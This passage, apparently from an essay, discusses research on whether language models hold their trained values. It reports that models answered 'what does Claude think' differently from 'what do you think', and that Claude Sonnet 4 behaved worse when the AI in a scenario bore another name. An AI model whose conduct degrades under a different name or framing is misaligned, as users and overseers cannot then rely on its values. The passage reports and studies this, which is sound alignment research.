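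Kutasov and colleagues found some signs that models don't hold their trained values in every situation. After training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers take this to mean that the model doesn't fully identify with the character of Claude. An actor who knows a character's opinions can also give different ones when asked for his own. But in the model's case, it isn't clear that the answer to "what do you think" is more genuine, because training produced both answers.

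Even a model that sincerely rejected one of its values would have trouble changing it. Reasoning in a conversation can change what the model says and does for the rest of that conversation, but it doesn't normally change the model's parameters, so the next conversation starts from the same dispositions. A person who reasons her way out of a prejudice one evening has at least some chance of still being free of it the next day.

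A model's reflection can have a lasting effect if developers train on what it writes, as they already do to some extent. When Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, Anthropic trained another copy of the model on the result, and that copy behaved far better than one trained on the first drafts. Claude's judgement therefore helped shape the dispositions of a later version. But Anthropic had told Claude to judge the answers by the constitution, and even a model that thought the constitution was mistaken would have been rewriting them to fit it.
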